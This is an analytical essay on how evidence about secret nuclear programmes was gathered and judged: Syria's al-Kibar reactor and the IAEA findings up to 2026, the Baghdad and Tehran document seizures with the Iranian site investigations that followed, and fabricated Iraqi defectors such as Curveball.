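The officials said they believed all four statements. The "low confidence" label on the fourth meant that it depended more on inference than on direct evidence.

The inference was a good one because the reactor had no equipment for generating electricity and Syria already had facilities better suited to research. The reactor was about the size of the one at Yongbyon, which produces 25 megawatts of heat. By the rule of thumb used for Dimona, 300 days of operation at that power would yield about 7.5 kilograms of plutonium, nearly enough for a first bomb. *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, a page from the American nonproliferation group NTI, puts the output at enough for one or two weapons a year.

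But American intelligence had found no reprocessing plant and no work on a warhead, and the officials could not say where Syria would have got the uranium to fuel the reactor. When a reporter asked about the missing plant, one of them agreed that the project made no sense without one. Syria may have hidden a plant well or not built it yet. The analysts may also have misunderstood the project, though nobody at the briefing offered a convincing alternative explanation.

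On the same day, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor "was not intended for peaceful purposes". This is compatible with what the intelligence officials said, but someone who heard only "low confidence" would have formed a very different impression.

### Why Bush refused to strike and Olmert did not wait

When Bush first heard of the reactor, his instructions were "Gotta be secret, and gotta be sure." A few years earlier, American claims about Iraq's weapons had proved false, and some of them had come from sources who made things up.

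Hayden later wrote that he had told Bush al-Kibar was part of a weapons program and that the CIA could think of no other use for it. He also passed on the "low confidence" rating. In his memoir, Bush says he told Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program". On 12 July Bush decided to send an envoy to Assad with an ultimatum to start dismantling the reactor under the supervision of the five permanent members of the Security Council. The Jerusalem Post's extract describes a slower plan, in which the United States would go first to the IAEA, then to the Security Council for sanctions, and consider force only if both failed.

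The "low confidence" rating gave Bush a respectable reason not to strike, but it was probably not decisive, and he might well have made the same choice had it been "medium". Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, feared that a strike would start a wider war, and she was trying to keep nuclear talks with North Korea alive. Others thought Americans would not tolerate a third war in the region. A few years earlier, according to the same extract, Bush had dropped a plan to bomb Sudan's air force over the killings in Darfur after advisers warned him against attacking another Muslim-majority country, a decision that had nothing to do with uncertain intelligence.

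Israel had the same evidence but a lower threshold for acting on it. Since bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Israel had held to a policy of stopping any enemy in the region from acquiring nuclear weapons, and it considered a plutonium reactor enough of a threat to act. Some participants in the Israeli discussions thought Assad had built the reactor only to impress other Arab states and would never let it become an existential threat, but most disagreed. Under a policy like Israel's, a state doesn't have to wait for proof of intent, which may come too late, but it could also strike a government that never meant to build a bomb.

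Olmert expected Assad to stall until the reactor was running, after which bombing it could contaminate the Euphrates. He also worried that once Assad knew of the discovery, he would build something like a kindergarten on the site to deter an attack. Ehud Barak, who became defense minister that summer, wanted more time to prepare for Syrian retaliation and argued that a careful strike soon after start-up would not contaminate the river.

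In June Israel sent commandos to within a mile of the site for more photographs and soil samples. Oleson, again following *Der Spiegel*, reports that the Syrians discovered the commandos before they had collected anything convincing. By early August Syria had finished the outside of the pump house and pipeline. The Americans then assumed that the reactor could start at any time, though they thought it more likely that weeks or months of testing would come first.

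Israel's security cabinet voted to bomb the reactor on 5 September, with one abstention. Eight aircraft took off shortly before midnight and dropped 17 tons of explosives on the building. The strike killed at least ten workers, and perhaps as many as three dozen.

### Seven months without public evidence

Israel said nothing about the raid and asked other governments to do the same. Psychologists who had profiled Assad for the Israeli military thought he would probably not retaliate if he could pretend nothing important had happened. Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's part in the project, but Rice persuaded Bush to honor Israel's request. The administration told 22 senior members of Congress that autumn but did not tell the rest of the relevant committees until April 2008. The Washington Times (2008) reported complaints from leading members about a "veil of secrecy".

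The official who explained the delay said the risk of war had receded and that publication would now serve several aims, including pressing North Korea to account fully for its nuclear activities. The timing of the release was therefore as political as that of the NCRI's announcements. Unlike with the NCRI's claims, however, analysts had first spent months trying to show that the photographs were fake or that the building was not a reactor.

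Syria did not retaliate, so the silence may have worked, but it also gave Syria time to destroy evidence. Workers covered the reactor vessel with tarpaulins, removed equipment, much of it at night, and demolished the ruins. By late October they had buried the remains, and they later put a new metal building on top. The IAEA first asked to inspect the site in 2008, according to *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026). If Israel or the United States had given the IAEA the photographs right after the strike, inspectors could at least have demanded access before the burial. Syria would probably have refused, but it would have had to do so while satellites were photographing the demolition.

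In the meantime, outside experts had little evidence. The Institute for Science and International Security found the site in satellite images that October and cautiously supported the idea that it was a reactor. NTI lists Joseph Cirincione, an American nonproliferation specialist, and the IAEA's ElBaradei among the skeptics. Their doubts were reasonable when the public case consisted of leaks and a satellite image of a box-shaped building. Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008) responded to news of the interior photographs with "Well, finally, some evidence."

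Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an empty military building, while Syria's ambassador to the United Nations insisted that Israel had not bombed anything. In AP (2008), Assad asked whether it was logical to leave a nuclear site without anti-aircraft guns. That argument is weak, because defenses would have drawn attention to the site, and Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya had no security fence. As al-bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026) points out, if the target had been an ordinary military building, the government could easily have allayed suspicion by inviting journalists to see the ruins.

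### What inspectors could establish by 2011

Syria let IAEA inspectors visit al-Kibar once, on 23 June 2008. Their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions. The IAEA judged this unlikely based on the particles' characteristics. Munitions that contain uranium normally use depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment, rather than natural uranium.

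The uranium particles were hard to reconcile with an empty military building, and this evidence did not depend on Israeli or American intelligence. But it did not prove that the building was a reactor. The Americans said Israel had struck before Syria loaded any fuel, so the uranium must have got there some other way.

Syria refused to let the IAEA return to al-Kibar or visit three other sites that might have been connected with it, and after August 2009 it stopped answering the agency's letters about the matter. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It cited the size of the building in ground photographs and satellite images, the layout of the site, the water pumps, the uranium particles in samples its inspectors had taken, and the gaps in Syria's explanation. The following month the agency's board found Syria in non-compliance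 and reported it to the Security Council.

The investigation then made almost no progress for more than a decade. The Islamic State group held the area from 2015 to 2017, and outside analysts worried about the roughly 50 metric tons of natural uranium they thought Syria had acquired for the reactor. In 2018 Israel finally acknowledged the strike.

### The hidden fuel and the unanswered questions

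In 2024, the last year of Assad's rule, the IAEA was able to take samples at the three related sites. Those from one site contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Arms Control Today (2025) quotes the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying that some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step in making fuel. The new Syrian authorities said they could not explain the particles, but promised full cooperation.

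The fuel turned up in 2026. Israel had been watching a place it called "Site 99", where it believed Assad's government had stored material from the reactor project. It had bombed the entrances soon after Assad fell. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Israel threatened to bomb the site again, and that the United States arranged for Syria to bring in the IAEA instead. Syrian officials told the Americans they had not known the site held nuclear material.

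On 17 July Syria notified the IAEA of a previously undeclared site, and inspectors went there in August. They had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material, Grossi said in ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). They found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal. Murphy's *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026) reports that 55 tons of it were in fuel rods and that the reactor's fuel had been made in Syria. These findings settled the question about fuel that the American officials could not answer in 2008, and showed that the outside estimate of 50 tons had been about right.

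Excavation at al-Kibar uncovered cooling equipment that the IAEA called consistent with a nuclear reactor. The agency also reported that one of the three related sites had been for "planned reprocessing activities", according to ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026). The lack of a reprocessing plant was a main reason for the "low confidence" rating in 2007, so this finding makes a weapons program considerably more likely. Still, Syria may never have built the plant, and no public evidence shows that it worked on a warhead.

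Grossi said the reactor's design was very efficient for making weapons material but that "intentions cannot be judged". He had previously told AP that some of Syria's activities were "probably related to nuclear weapons". Inspectors can now weigh and photograph the fuel, but any evidence of a decision to build a bomb would be only in the records or memories of the few people around Assad who knew about the project. One of them was probably General Mohammed Suleiman, who escorted the inspectors in June 2008. Snipers killed him at his seaside home less than six weeks later, in what Makovsky describes as a suspected Israeli operation.

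On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. A few days earlier, the Institute for Science and International Security had objected that the new findings left gaps in what was known about reprocessing and North Korea's help (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). Grossi said nobody had asked him to investigate the North Korean connection further. In December, Pescali (2026) noted in *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance* that excavation was continuing and that the United Nations no longer had a panel to track North Korea's involvement.

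## Archives seized in Baghdad in 1991 and Tehran in 2018

In Baghdad in 1991 and Tehran in 2018, outsiders took the working papers of whole weapons programs, whereas the photographs from al-Kibar showed one building. UN inspectors found the Iraqi papers and spent days in a car park refusing to hand them over. Israeli agents stole the Iranian ones from a warehouse. Each collection showed that a government had been designing a nuclear weapon while denying it. The Iranian papers also helped the IAEA find places where its inspectors detected uranium that Iran had never declared. But they mostly describe work from 1999 to 2003, so they reveal little about what Iran has done since.

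### The inspectors in the car park

The inspectors in Iraq had a legal right to the documents. In resolution 687, passed in April 1991, the Security Council ordered the IAEA to inspect Iraq's nuclear capabilities at the places Iraq declared and any others UNSCOM chose, according to an IAEA chronology (1991). In resolution 707, passed that August, the Council demanded access to any records the inspectors wanted to see.

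Iraq had at first helped inspectors account for nuclear material that the IAEA already knew about. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) describes how Iraqi staff at Tuwaitha helped measure the safeguarded uranium and readily showed inspectors the farmland where they had buried highly enriched fuel during the bombing. By the summer Iraq had also admitted to secret enrichment, but it still denied that it wanted a weapon.

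On 23 September 1991 an IAEA team led by David Kay made a surprise search of a building in Baghdad and found papers on weapons work. Iraqi soldiers took the papers back and held the team for more than 12 hours, the European Stars and Stripes (1991) reported. The inspectors then refused to hand over a second set of documents, and Iraq would not let them leave with it. They stayed in a parking lot for four days, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, or three, according to the IAEA's *Photo Gallery 3, Inspection Findings 1991-1998*. Iraq eventually let them leave with the documents.

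The papers included a progress report on the design of an implosion bomb, covering the first five months of 1990. Iraq could no longer deny that it had done weapons work, though it kept playing down the designers' aims until 1995. The papers ended a few months too early to expose the crash program.

The provenance of the Baghdad documents was unusually good because inspectors had picked them up themselves, in the program's offices, during a search that Iraq did not expect. The main doubt concerns the papers that soldiers confiscated on the first day, which gave Iraqi officials a chance to remove some of them.

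### The Tehran warehouse

Israeli agents broke into the Tehran warehouse on the night of 31 January 2018. They took some 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs holding another 55,000 files, including photographs and videos. Israel estimates that this was about a fifth of what was there. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced the theft on 30 April.

The fullest independent account is *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019), written by six members of Harvard's Belfer Center, including a former CIA officer and a former US official responsible for nuclear nonproliferation. Israeli intelligence officials told them that Iran had assembled the archive in 2015 and 2016, as negotiations over its nuclear program were ending. Iranian staff had indexed the papers in hundreds of binders. The discs were less orderly and included some duplicate files. Iran kept everything in shipping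 containers on flatbed trailers, ready to move, and very few officials knew the location.

A government may keep such complete evidence against itself because much of what a weapons program produces is knowledge. If Iran had burned the results of its explosive tests, it would have had to repeat the tests to restart the program, and satellites or informants might have noticed. Iraq had made a similar choice when it hid its weapons papers in 1991. A large program also needs budgets, orders and minutes. Some of the Iranian binders held correspondence with the IAEA, which would have helped officials keep their story consistent for years.

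Arnold and colleagues think Iran kept the archive at least partly so that it could return to weapons work later. That is a reasonable inference, though the officials who ordered the indexing may simply have been unwilling to destroy years of expensive research. Indexing the files well and keeping them in one place also made them easier to steal.

### How outsiders judged the papers

The Harvard group's visit to Israel in January 2019 consisted of briefings by the service that had stolen the papers. Israeli officials showed the visitors copies of some documents and photographs, and a few originals. They blurred classified details of weapon designs. Nobody in the group specialized in authenticating documents or could read Farsi.

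The visitors concluded that they could not be certain the papers were authentic, or tell whether pages they had not seen would clear Iran of some of the charges. They still found the case for authenticity convincing, because the papers were so detailed and agreed so well with what was already public.

The agreement with public information is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forger could also have read the IAEA's published reports, which drew partly on other documents of disputed origin that surfaced in 2004. The volume of material is better evidence, since inventing tens of thousands of consistent pages, photographs and videos would take enormous work. The best test is whether the papers led to something on the ground that nobody had published, and only the IAEA could run that test.

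Israel gave full copies of the Tehran archive to the IAEA, the United States, Britain and France. The IAEA did not have the full set until months after its first briefings, because it first had to make sure that only cleared staff from states with nuclear weapons would see the design information.

Iran called the archive a fabrication. Its mission to the United Nations said it was "laughably absurd" that Iran would leave sensitive information in "some random warehouse". But guards would have drawn attention to the warehouse. Bashar al-Assad made a similar argument about the lack of anti-aircraft guns at al-Kibar, and it has the same weakness.

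### What the papers showed about the Amad Plan

Iran called its weapons program the Amad Plan. By 2015 the IAEA had concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. The table separates what was public by then from what Arnold and colleagues learned from the archive.

| Subject | Public record by 2015 | What the archive added |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Weapons work under government direction, possibly only to have the option of a bomb | An approved and budgeted plan to build five weapons and test one underground |
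| Overall progress | Nothing beyond feasibility and scientific studies | A finished design and preparations to manufacture it |
| Explosive tests | Reports of a large test chamber at Parchin, a military site, and of one big experiment elsewhere | Many photographs of the chamber, a second chamber with X-ray equipment, and more tests |
| Uranium parts | Mock parts made from other dense materials | A finished design for the parts, and a tunnel at Parchin where Iran meant to make them |
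| Foreign help | A. Q. Khan's network and one former Soviet weapons expert | More than a dozen foreign experts, but no sign of help from a foreign government |
| After 2003 | Some activities, but no coordinated effort | Coordinated research to fill technical gaps |

The biggest correction is to the IAEA's final assessment of 2015, which said the work had not gone beyond studies and acquiring some relevant skills. Arnold and colleagues write that this "was not correct". According to the Israeli reading of the papers, Iran had acquired several foreign weapon designs, developed its own from them and settled on one version to build. It was also choosing places for a nuclear test.

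Each of the five bombs was to yield 10 kilotons, somewhat less than the Hiroshima bomb. At least one document indicates that a high-level committee approved the plan. The document does not list the committee's members, but at that time they included President Mohammad Khatami and Hassan Rouhani, who was president when Israel stole the archive. If the document is authentic, the weapons program was state policy rather than the private project of a few scientists.

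Iran was still far from having a bomb, because it had almost no working centrifuges and therefore no highly enriched uranium. Arnold and colleagues find it odd that the leadership decided in the late 1990s to build weapons it had no way of fueling. One possible explanation is that Iran planned to buy highly enriched uranium abroad, since one document sets aside money for this. The papers Israel took apparently contain no explanation of who was supposed to sell it.

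The engineers did most of their practice casting and machining with tungsten, apparently because uranium would have left traces that inspectors could detect. When they were ordered to stop, they had bought the equipment for the Parchin tunnel but had not installed it. Israeli and American intelligence knew the tunnel existed but had not recognized it as nuclear. Analysts had the same difficulty with satellite images of al-Kibar until they saw pictures of the inside.

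In late 2003 Iran halted work at the large facilities that outsiders could identify. The program's leaders then met to decide what to continue. They divided the remaining research into projects with a plausible civilian purpose, which they could do openly, and projects without one, which they would hide. The projects they could do openly included improving the measurement of neutrons.

Israeli officials also told the visitors that about 70 percent of the Amad staff had moved to SPND, the defense ministry organization that also features in the NCRI's claims. That figure came from Israeli intelligence outside the archive. The archive's papers largely end in the mid-2000s, and Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that the papers do not show what Iran's leaders have wanted since then. Iran assembled the archive in 2015 and 2016, which is some evidence about its leaders' intentions in those years,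 but a government can preserve old designs without having decided to use them.

### From a photograph to a uranium particle

The IAEA began asking Iran about four undeclared sites in 2019. The most complete account is the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), which its Board of Governors had requested. In it, the agency reports using material from third parties along with its own inspections and satellite images, but does not identify which information came from the Tehran archive. *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) connects the sites to the Amad Plan as the archive describes it. Iran also says the allegations come from Israeli documents, though it calls those documents fake.

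The site the IAEA calls Marivan, near the town of Abadeh, shows how an old photograph could lead to a physical sample. The agency had ground-level photographs of an explosives test area, and analysts located it by matching the distinctive shapes of the mountains to commercial satellite images.

In July 2019 satellite images showed buildings disappearing from the site's support area. The demolition began right after the IAEA told Iran what it had found in samples from another site. On 17 July the agency asked Iran to stop the demolition. In August it sent questions with photographs attached and got no answer. In January 2020 it asked to visit, and Iran refused. The two sides reached an agreement on 26 August 2020, and inspectors took samples the next day, about a year after the first questions.

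The samples from the support area contained particles of depleted uranium. The inspectors could not get into the control bunker at the test area, and within five months Iran had demolished it. Iran said the bunker had sheltered bomb disposal teams while they destroyed old munitions. The IAEA did not believe this, because people at a large outdoor range can protect themselves by standing far enough away.

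The IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out four tests there in 2003 with full-size hemispherical implosion systems. Iran had also tested shielding for neutron detectors that it planned to use in later experiments. The agency does not know whether those experiments took place. Albright and colleagues think Iran was preparing a "cold test", in which engineers set off a complete bomb with natural or depleted uranium in place of the weapons-grade core.

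The particles sampled at Marivan turned out to be weak evidence of the explosive tests. In 2023 Iran suggested that they came from mining by another country there in the 1960s and 1970s. The IAEA accepted this as a possible explanation and stopped treating the matter as outstanding, but it did not change its view of the tests, which depends mainly on photographs and other documents.

### Varamin and Turquzabad

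The physical evidence is better at Varamin, which the IAEA also found by matching ground photographs with satellite images. The agency believes that Iran ran a pilot plant there from 1999 to 2003 to process uranium ore into oxide and possibly make small amounts of the gas that centrifuges use. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004, but inspectors who took samples in 2020 still found particles of processed natural uranium. Iran said the site had produced sodium sulfate, a common industrial chemical, but the samples and satellite images did not support this.

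According to the IAEA, staff at Varamin had sorted the plant's equipment and material into 13 shipping containers and labeled five essential and eight non-essential. The agency thinks these containers ended up at Turquzabad, a yard of warehouses and scrap in Tehran, and stayed there until 2018.

Netanyahu named Turquzabad in a speech at the United Nations in September 2018. Israel probably learned of the store there from a source other than the archive, since the archive's papers largely end in the mid-2000s and Iran used the store from 2009. The Harvard group asked about it briefly, and the Israelis showed them no evidence beyond what was in the speech.

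Iran had started emptying the site in July 2018, less than three months after Netanyahu announced the theft of the archive. Arnold and colleagues suggest that his announcement may have alerted Iran that Israel might also know about the second store. The IAEA did not question Iran immediately after the September speech because it could not at first confirm the claim. In November it saw workers scraping the ground. The containers had gone by the time inspectors took samples on 22 February 2019.

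Even so, the samples contained several kinds of processed uranium. Some particles were low-enriched uranium, with up to 18 percent uranium-235, and the IAEA has no explanation for these. The IAEA's February report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), points out that the work at Varamin cannot account for all the kinds found. Contaminated equipment from elsewhere must also have passed through the yard, unless someone planted the particles, as Iran alleges.

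Iran's allegation of sabotage is difficult to disprove, but little evidence supports it. Inspectors had noticed an unusual number of security cameras at one warehouse and asked for any footage of the saboteurs. Iran answered that it had installed the cameras only after Netanyahu's speech. The IAEA says that published photographs, including some in the Iranian media, show the cameras there before the speech. Iran denies that such photographs exist.

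### The uranium missing from the accounts

Iran demolished the fourth site, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, so thoroughly in 2003 and 2004 that the IAEA later saw no point in taking samples there. The case against Iran depends on documents and careful accounting.

The IAEA believes that in 2003 scientists at Lavisan-Shian drilled into a disc of natural uranium metal and used the flakes to make neutron initiators, which release a burst of neutrons to start the chain reaction as a bomb implodes. According to the IAEA, Iran tested the initiators in small-scale implosion systems on 15 February and 3 July 2003. The scientists had about 10 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal, which the IAEA traces to experiments in the 1990s at a Tehran laboratory called Jaber Ibn Hayan.

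Iran declared those experiments in 2003, and the IAEA put the leftover metal and waste under seal. For years nobody could measure accurately how much uranium the waste contained, so the accounts used Iran's own figure. In 2022 Iran took 302.7 kilograms of metal and waste to a plant in Isfahan and dissolved it. The IAEA then found more uranium in the tanks than Iran had said it was putting in.

Inspectors could work out how much had come from the laboratory because its uranium contained a known trace of uranium-236. The laboratory had made nearly all its metal from a single imported batch. The extra uranium in the tanks contained no uranium-236, so it diluted the trace:

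laboratory uranium = all uranium in the tanks × (uranium-236 share in the tanks ÷ uranium-236 share in the laboratory's uranium)

For example, if the share in the tanks were nine-tenths of the laboratory's, one-tenth of the uranium would have come from elsewhere. The calculation showed that the sealed waste had contained less uranium than Iran declared in 2003, so some of the uranium from the experiments must have gone elsewhere before the IAEA sealed the rest. The agency cannot say whether Iran used it up, mixed it with declared material or still has it.

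Iran said the tanks had contained leftovers from earlier work, which would explain the extra uranium but not the shortfall in the waste. In February 2024 it submitted corrected accounts, which the IAEA accepted for the Isfahan plant, but Iran withdrew them that October.

This measurement is the strongest corroboration in the investigation because it did not depend on any Israeli document. It also weakens the sabotage theory, because some particles from Turquzabad have the same isotopic composition as the laboratory's uranium, so a saboteur would have needed uranium from the same imported batch.

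The ten kilograms of natural uranium contained only about 70 grams of uranium-235, far too little for the core of a weapon. The uranium matters because of what Iran apparently did with it and because Iran was obliged to declare it.

### The votes of 2025 and 2026

The IAEA report of May 2025 concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan were part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s. It also found no credible sign of such a program continuing. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* noted that American intelligence agreed with the second finding.

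Albright and colleagues thought the report did not go far enough, because it covered four sites while the archive describes roughly 15 other major ones. They write that Iran designed the underground enrichment plant at Fordow as part of the Amad Plan, to make weapons-grade uranium, and kept building it after 2003. Because this work continued after the main program stopped, they consider it misleading to describe the whole effort as over. By 2025 Fordow was making highly enriched uranium.

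On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). The IAEA resolution based the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and sites. The Board did not have to decide whether every page of the archive was authentic, because Iran had to explain the particles regardless of what led inspectors to look for them.

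Israel attacked Iran the next day. By the end of June the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. A few weeks before a second war began on 28 February 2026, Iran told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA 2026).

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council over the old uranium traces. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) noted that this was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years, and that Russia and China would probably block sanctions. On the same day the Board cleared Syria, where a new government had let inspectors in.

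By then the old traces were a much smaller problem than Iran's current stockpile. Before the bombing Iran had 972 pounds of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, which contained more than 3,000 times as much uranium-235 as the 10 kilograms of natural metal at Lavisan-Shian. The IAEA has not been able to check the stockpile since. In November 2026 it asked Iran for "incremental steps" toward inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported Iran's reply that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat. The archive cannot help inspectors find the stockpile, because Iran produced it many years after most of the papers were written.

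### Old information, selective release and timing

Iran argues that the matter was already closed, in a reply to the May 2025 report that the IAEA circulated as the *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In December 2015, as part of the nuclear deal, the Board took note of the IAEA's final assessment and declared that this "closes the Board's consideration of this item".

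Arnold and colleagues reject that reading of the 2015 decision, arguing that the IAEA still has a right and an obligation to follow up new information if it raises doubts about whether all of Iran's nuclear material is under safeguards. The Arms Control Association accepts that the inquiry into past weapons work ended in 2015, but regards the newer investigation as a separate matter of accounting for nuclear material. On this view, Iran must account for its uranium even though it doesn't have to confess to a weapons program. This seems right, because otherwise a state could escape its obligations by hiding material until an inquiry ended.

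Some critics also say the archive contained little news, and the Arms Control Association calls the IAEA's findings "not revelatory". Everyone following the subject did already believe that Iran had once had a weapons program, but the archive considerably changed what was known about it, especially how far the designers had got (see the table above). Most of the new facts concern events before 2004. They make it more likely that Iran could build a bomb quickly once it had the material, but they are not evidence that it had decided to.

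The objection about selective release is harder to dismiss. Israeli agents chose which fifth of the archive to take, and Israel then chose what to show journalists and scholars. The agents apparently chose well, since they took management documents covering the whole program, but those are also the most incriminating ones. Giving the IAEA a full copy of the seized material helped with Israel's selection of what to show, but not with the agents' selection of what to take. Iran cannot easily produce exonerating pages from the archive, because it denies that the archive exists.

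The public still has to rely on what Israel released and on the few people who have seen more. Some prominent Israelis have proposed publishing the whole archive online, but Arnold and colleagues strongly advise against it because the archive contains detailed weapon designs. Outsiders therefore cannot examine the documents behind some of the most important claims, such as the leadership's approval and the number of foreign experts, and dust samples cannot confirm these claims.

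The timing of the presentation was plainly political. Israel had held the papers for three months when Netanyahu presented them, eight days before President Donald Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal. Netanyahu opposed the deal and argued that the archive proved it was based on lies. That is a good reason to be wary of his interpretation, but it does not make the papers false. The uranium particles turned up later in samples that IAEA inspectors took themselves.

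The archive did not clearly support the policy that Netanyahu wanted. Arnold and colleagues disagreed among themselves about the deal, but all accepted that limits on Iran's supply of enriched uranium mattered even more if Iran knew more about building a bomb than anyone had thought. The deal had imposed such limits. It had also given the IAEA wider access, which Iran ended in February 2021.

### Iran's claim to have taken Israeli files

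In June 2025, shortly before the Board's vote, Iran announced that its intelligence service had obtained thousands of documents on Israel's nuclear program. The intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, promised to publish them, but Iran gave no evidence at the time, so outsiders could not check the claim. By contrast, Netanyahu displayed documents when he announced the Tehran theft, and Israel later let foreign specialists see some of them and gave the IAEA a full copy.

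Even if Iran's files on Israel's nuclear program are authentic, inspectors could not follow them up by taking samples, as they did at Varamin, because the IAEA has no right to do so at Dimona. Outsiders could compare the files with Mordechai Vanunu's photographs and figures, but these are now about 40 years old.

There is better evidence that Iran obtained documents from the IAEA itself. Arnold and colleagues reported in 2019, citing Israeli officials, that the archive showed Iran had sometimes known in advance what inspectors would ask and which sites they wanted to visit. The IAEA said in its May 2025 report that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analyzed the agency's highly confidential documents. Knowing inspectors' plans in advance would have given Iran time to clean up a site before they arrived.

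## False defectors, forged papers and documents of disputed origin

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies relied on several Iraqi defectors who made things up, and on reports based on forged letters about uranium from Niger. In each case someone had found good reason to doubt the claims before the war, but American leaders repeated them anyway. Two sets of papers about Iran, from 2004 and 2009, are harder to judge. Iran calls them forgeries. The archive that Israel took from Tehran later supported much of what they describe, but it does not prove that every page is genuine.

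### Khidir Hamza's rank and predictions

Khidir Hamza, a nuclear physicist trained in the United States, joined Iraq's nuclear program in 1972 and fled in August 1994. Americans heard that he had been very senior. The Middle East Forum's *Saddam's Bombmaker* (2001) introduced him as director general of the nuclear program from 1987, and Publishers Weekly's *Saddam's Bombmaker*, a review of his memoir, called him Saddam's right-hand man.

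Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the program, described Hamza as much less important than Hamza claimed. According to UNSCOM's note of Kamel's 1995 interview, Hamza had worked at a design center in Baghdad but "was useless and was always looking for promotions", and had then moved to Baghdad University before leaving Iraq. Kamel also called him a "professional liar", though Kamel himself was untruthful about the bomb program and had reason to belittle anyone who might contradict him. Both men said that Hamza had worked for the program, and they differed mainly on how important he was.

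Wikipedia's *Khidir Hamza* quotes David Albright, who had inspected Iraq's nuclear sites, as saying that Hamza had "some good information" about the program up to his departure, "but that's it". Hamza's public warnings were mostly about the period after he left. In November 2000 he told an audience at the Carnegie Endowment that he strongly believed Saddam was still pursuing nuclear weapons. In 2002 he told a Senate committee that Iraq had more than ten tons of uranium and one ton of slightly enriched uranium, enough for three bombs by 2005.

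Those quantities are about right for three bombs, which made Hamza's claim sound expert. If the ten tons were natural uranium and the other ton contained 3 percent uranium-235, Iraq had about 100 kilograms of uranium-235. That is four times the IAEA's benchmark for one bomb, but enrichment always leaves some uranium-235 in the waste. Iraq could not have extracted the uranium-235 without a working enrichment plant, however. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* reports that the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that enrichment work had essentially ended in 1991.

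Al-Atraqchi noted in *Who is Khidhir Hamza?* that Hamza had earlier stressed Iraq's chemical and biological work and only later its nuclear work. Hamza had been outside Iraq the whole time, so the change was not based on anything new he had seen there himself.

### The Iraqi National Congress and its defectors

The Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group led by Ahmad Chalabi, wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam. Unlike the NCRI, which mostly kept its informants anonymous, the INC brought defectors to American officials, who could question them.

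One was a former Iraqi major whom the INC's representatives in Washington introduced to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which questioned him in February 2002. He said Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile biological weapons laboratories to evade inspectors. He passed a lie-detector test, according to The Vindicator's *Source wasn't trusted*. The CIA and a foreign intelligence service nevertheless judged him a fabricator, and in May the DIA sent other agencies a notice saying so.

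The DIA did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognize which report it applied to. By July they were using his claim again. It appeared in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the joint assessment of the US intelligence agencies, and then in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The WMD Commission, which President Bush set up to investigate the intelligence failure, found that a DIA official who knew about the notice had attended two meetings to check the speech. The official said he had not realized that the claim came from this source.

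A second INC defector told American officials that Iraq might be building a new nuclear facility, and the estimate included his report too. The CIA later judged him a fabricator and concluded that the INC had been "directing" him.

Americans still disagree about how much damage the INC did. The CIA called the effect of the INC's two sources on the estimate negligible, and Chalabi told The New York Sun that this vindicated the group. In 2006 the Senate Intelligence Committee called the agencies' use of a source linked to the INC a "serious error", while five Republican members argued that the group's defectors had played little role, according to the news report *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief*. "Negligible" is fair if it refers only to the number of reports, but the major also seemed to corroborate a much more important source, which made that source's story look stronger.

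### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The Iraqi whom American intelligence called "Curveball" talked about biological weapons, not nuclear ones, but no other false defector has left such a full public record. In *The Record on Curveball*, Prados (2007) follows CBS News in identifying him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, who arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that he was a chemical engineer and that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants.

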